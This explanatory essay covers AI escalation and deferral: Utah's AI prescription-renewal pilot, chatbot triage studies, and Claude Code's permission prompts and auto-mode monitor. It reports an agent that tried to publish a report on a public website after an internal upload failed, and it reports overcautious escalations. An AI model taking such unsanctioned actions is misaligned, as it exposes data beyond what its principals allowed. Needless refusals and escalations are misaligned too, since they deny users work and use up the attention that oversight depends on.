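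*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer and asks for an answer and a numerical confidence. With a penalty of 4, answering breaks even at 80% confidence. A model that reports 70% confidence and still answers is acting inconsistently with its reported confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate.

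Training can directly target the choice of whether to answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier methods that rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones fixed a single level of risk tolerance. One earlier attempt to vary the confidence target in the prompt failed because the model behaved much the same at every target. The paper's method trains a model to adjust when it answers according to the target. A hospital and a quiz app could then use the same model with different targets, much as two clinics can use RetCAD at different thresholds. Each would still have to check the results on its own questions.

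### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The system handles only renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The list covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need regular laboratory tests.

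For each request, the system checks the prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), any case that is complex, involves conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines must go to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

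In May the state's AI office proposed more triggers for particular drugs. A patient on the blood thinner apixaban, for example, would answer questions about unusual bruising, recent aspirin use and planned surgery, and a single "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The office also wanted to remove the heart drug flecainide from the list.

Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that doctors would review the system's first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class before it could act alone in that class. These reviews can reveal a common fault but would probably miss a rare, dangerous one. If all 250 decisions were correct, the true error rate would probably be below 1.2%. But if one renewal in 1,000 would do serious harm, there is a 78% chance that the 250 reviews would include no such case.

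The state's letter describes three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews every renewal soon afterwards, and in phase three, doctors check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in phase two. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

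### What the first five months showed

The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. The next table applies those percentages to 1,000 requests.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
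| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| System escalated to a doctor | 193 | 87 |

Measured against the first doctor's opinion, the system escalated 193 of the 258 requests that needed a doctor's attention, a sensitivity of 75%, and its specificity was 88%. A second doctor then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and at least one of the two approved 97% of all recommended renewals. If only renewals that neither doctor approved count as misses, the sensitivity rises to 90%.

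The higher figure is biased upward because only the renewals that the first doctor questioned got a second opinion. Those second opinions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, since nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first doctor had approved. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

All the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. The AI office's memorandum explains that a pharmacy dispensing record doesn't reliably show a recent blood test, a new kidney disease or a hospital visit at which someone stopped the drug. If the patient doesn't mention these, the software and the doctor can both miss them. In the Allegheny study, screeners caught the score's mistakes partly because they had heard the call. The office decided to encourage, but not require, patients to share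 their full records or have a free video consultation.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. It added in its memorandum that ordinary clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Without the software, those patients may run out of medicine. The board's objection would be stronger in phase three, when doctors review only a sample of renewals.

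In an early update on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the office as saying of the unnecessary escalations that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would change the threshold, so the first five months' figures would no longer describe the system in use.

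### Chatbots that judge urgency

Doctronic's software escalates cases to the company's doctors. But a consumer chatbot can only advise someone to seek care, and its maker may never learn whether they did.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department. Three doctors had set the right answers.

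In cases with a single right answer, the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses (52%) about emergencies. It recommended too much urgency in 83 of 128 responses (65%) about patients who could stay at home, though it sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

The 52% comes from 64 responses about only two illnesses, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. The chatbot underrated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and a dangerous complication of diabetes in five of 32. It underrated none of the emergencies in another 128 responses, which covered stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies. It seems to be weaker at recognising emergencies that depend on how a patient's condition is developing. The format also forced the chatbot to pick one level, whereas in conversation it might have added a warning about when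 to go to hospital.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Too much urgency | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Too little urgency, high-risk cases only | 8% | 16% | 22% |

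These rates are much lower than ChatGPT Health's, but the cases differed, so the comparison doesn't measure progress. All three models underrated high-risk cases, where delay does the most harm, more often than average. The high-risk figures come from only 50 responses per model. Grok both underrated and overrated more cases than ChatGPT, so a different threshold alone would not explain the gap.

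### How often agents ask, and what users do

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, its default setting required the user to approve each command or file change. The agent can also stop on its own to ask what the user meant, or present a plan for approval before it starts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, although Anthropic notes that some may have been adjusting the settings to their taste. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, ai-agent-economy's blog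 post on the study, reports that the agent stopped for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it.

When an agent asks for permission often, users can start approving out of habit, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

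Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a second program to check each action instead of asking the user.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Auto mode allowed | 110 | 6 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. If it had instead referred those commands to the testers, and they had answered as before, only 137 commands, or 13%, would have been stopped. As in Scotland's eye programme, the second check could only drop cases the first had caught, and here it would have dropped most of them. Telling the testers that the software had flagged a command might help, since people in the Serengeti experiment did slightly better when told that a case had been deferred.

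Anthropic sells the agent and had a reason to want this result. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But their attention fell over the session, as one would expect from the finding that radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

### Attention as capacity

An agent should not ask about everything that could go wrong. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, C the harm it would do, h the chance that the user would spot the problem, and a the cost of the interruption. If the user never refuses a safe action, asking is worthwhile when

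p > a / (h × C)

Suppose wrongly deleting a company's customer records is as bad as 10,000 interruptions. If the user spots 17% of dangerous commands, the agent should ask whenever the risk of a wrong deletion is above one in 1,700. If the user spots only 5%, the threshold rises to one in 500. Below the threshold, the interruption outweighs the harm that asking would be expected to prevent, so the agent should find a safer method or leave the action to an automatic check. An action that would do great harm may need a block that the user can't click through.

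Each needless question also lowers h for later questions, much as a false referral lengthens the queue at an eye clinic. The question uses up attention the user may need to review a dangerous command an hour later.

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about how to do the job rather than safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. Asking users to approve one plan may therefore be more useful than asking them to approve 50 separate commands.

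A plan can't cover everything an agent might do. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Nobody reading a plan to upload the report would have expected that. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

### The four questions for each act

| | Model replies "I don't know" | Utah's service refers to a doctor | Agent asks its user |
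|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the case, and how many can they take? | Nobody, unless the user looks elsewhere | Doctronic's doctors, who now check every renewal as well | One user, whose attention falls as requests add up |
| What does a miss cost, and would a later check catch it? | Anything from a lost quiz point to a dangerous dose, and the user may never find out | Harm from an unsuitable drug, with another check at the next renewal, within about 90 days | Anything from a spoiled scratch file to permanent loss of data, often before anyone can check |
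| What does a false referral cost? | The user loses a correct answer | A wait, and perhaps missed doses | An interruption, and less attention for the next request |
| How does anyone know the error rate? | Tests on questions with known answers | Doctors' reviews, of every case now and a sample later | Planted dangerous commands and studies of past sessions |

### Why eye screening's methods don't transfer directly

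An eye programme can set one threshold because every case is a photograph of a retina and the possible results are the same each time. Requests to a language model have no such common form, and irrelevant details can change the response. In the ChatGPT Health study, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when a patient described suicidal thoughts, but in none when the same message included normal blood test results. An eye programme can test for blur or small pupils because these are known problems, but nobody can list in advance everything a person might add to a message.

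The harm an error could do also changes from one request to the next. Eye graders in England follow written rules for a short list of grades, but in a single coding session, an agent may run a harmless command and then one that could shut down a business. The agent therefore has to estimate the harm as well as the chance of error, and it can get either wrong.

Companies often update these products. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health at one point in time and warn that updates may change its behaviour. A screening programme can refuse a new version of its software until someone has tested it, but a person using a consumer chatbot usually cannot.

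Many requests also have no agreed right answer. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. In half of the ChatGPT Health cases, doctors considered two levels of urgency reasonable. Eye graders can use written rules to settle disagreements, but nobody has such rules for deciding whether an essay needed another source or whether an agent should have asked which of two files to edit.

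The person who receives the case may also be less accurate than the system. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* found that nurses in a children's emergency department matched the physicians' urgency rating for 53.1% of patients, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. If the physicians were right, a nurse checking ChatGPT's ratings could easily have made them worse, but might have improved Grok's.

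Coding agents make this problem more common because people with no training in programming can now use them. These users can explain what they want better than anyone else, so it's worth asking them about the goal. But they can't judge whether a database command is safe, so asking them for permission only moves responsibility to them.

### Narrow uses can be more like screening

These difficulties come mostly from letting a model take any request, and a company or regulator can reduce them by narrowing the job. Utah's pilot uses a fixed list of drugs and a set interview, then either renews the prescription or refers the case to a trained doctor. If volumes grow, the state can measure errors as England does. At 10,000 renewals a month, doctors could check a 10% sample of 1,000, which would be enough to notice if the share of questionable renewals rose from 3% to 6%.

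An open-ended product can also include a narrow question. Claude Code accepts almost any programming task, but whether to allow a particular command is a yes-or-no question that comes up very often. Because the question is narrow, Anthropic could plant commands with a known right answer and count the misses. A health chatbot could switch to a fixed set of questions whenever someone mentions trouble breathing, and its maker could test that part separately.

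The argument seems right while the job stays narrow, but success creates pressure to widen it. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that in October 2026 Utah announced new pilots that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, this time with outside evaluators. The state did not require full medical records mainly because the drug list already left out the medicines for which those records matter most. Each addition to the list weakens that reason, so the state would have to reconsider the records rule along with the new drugs.
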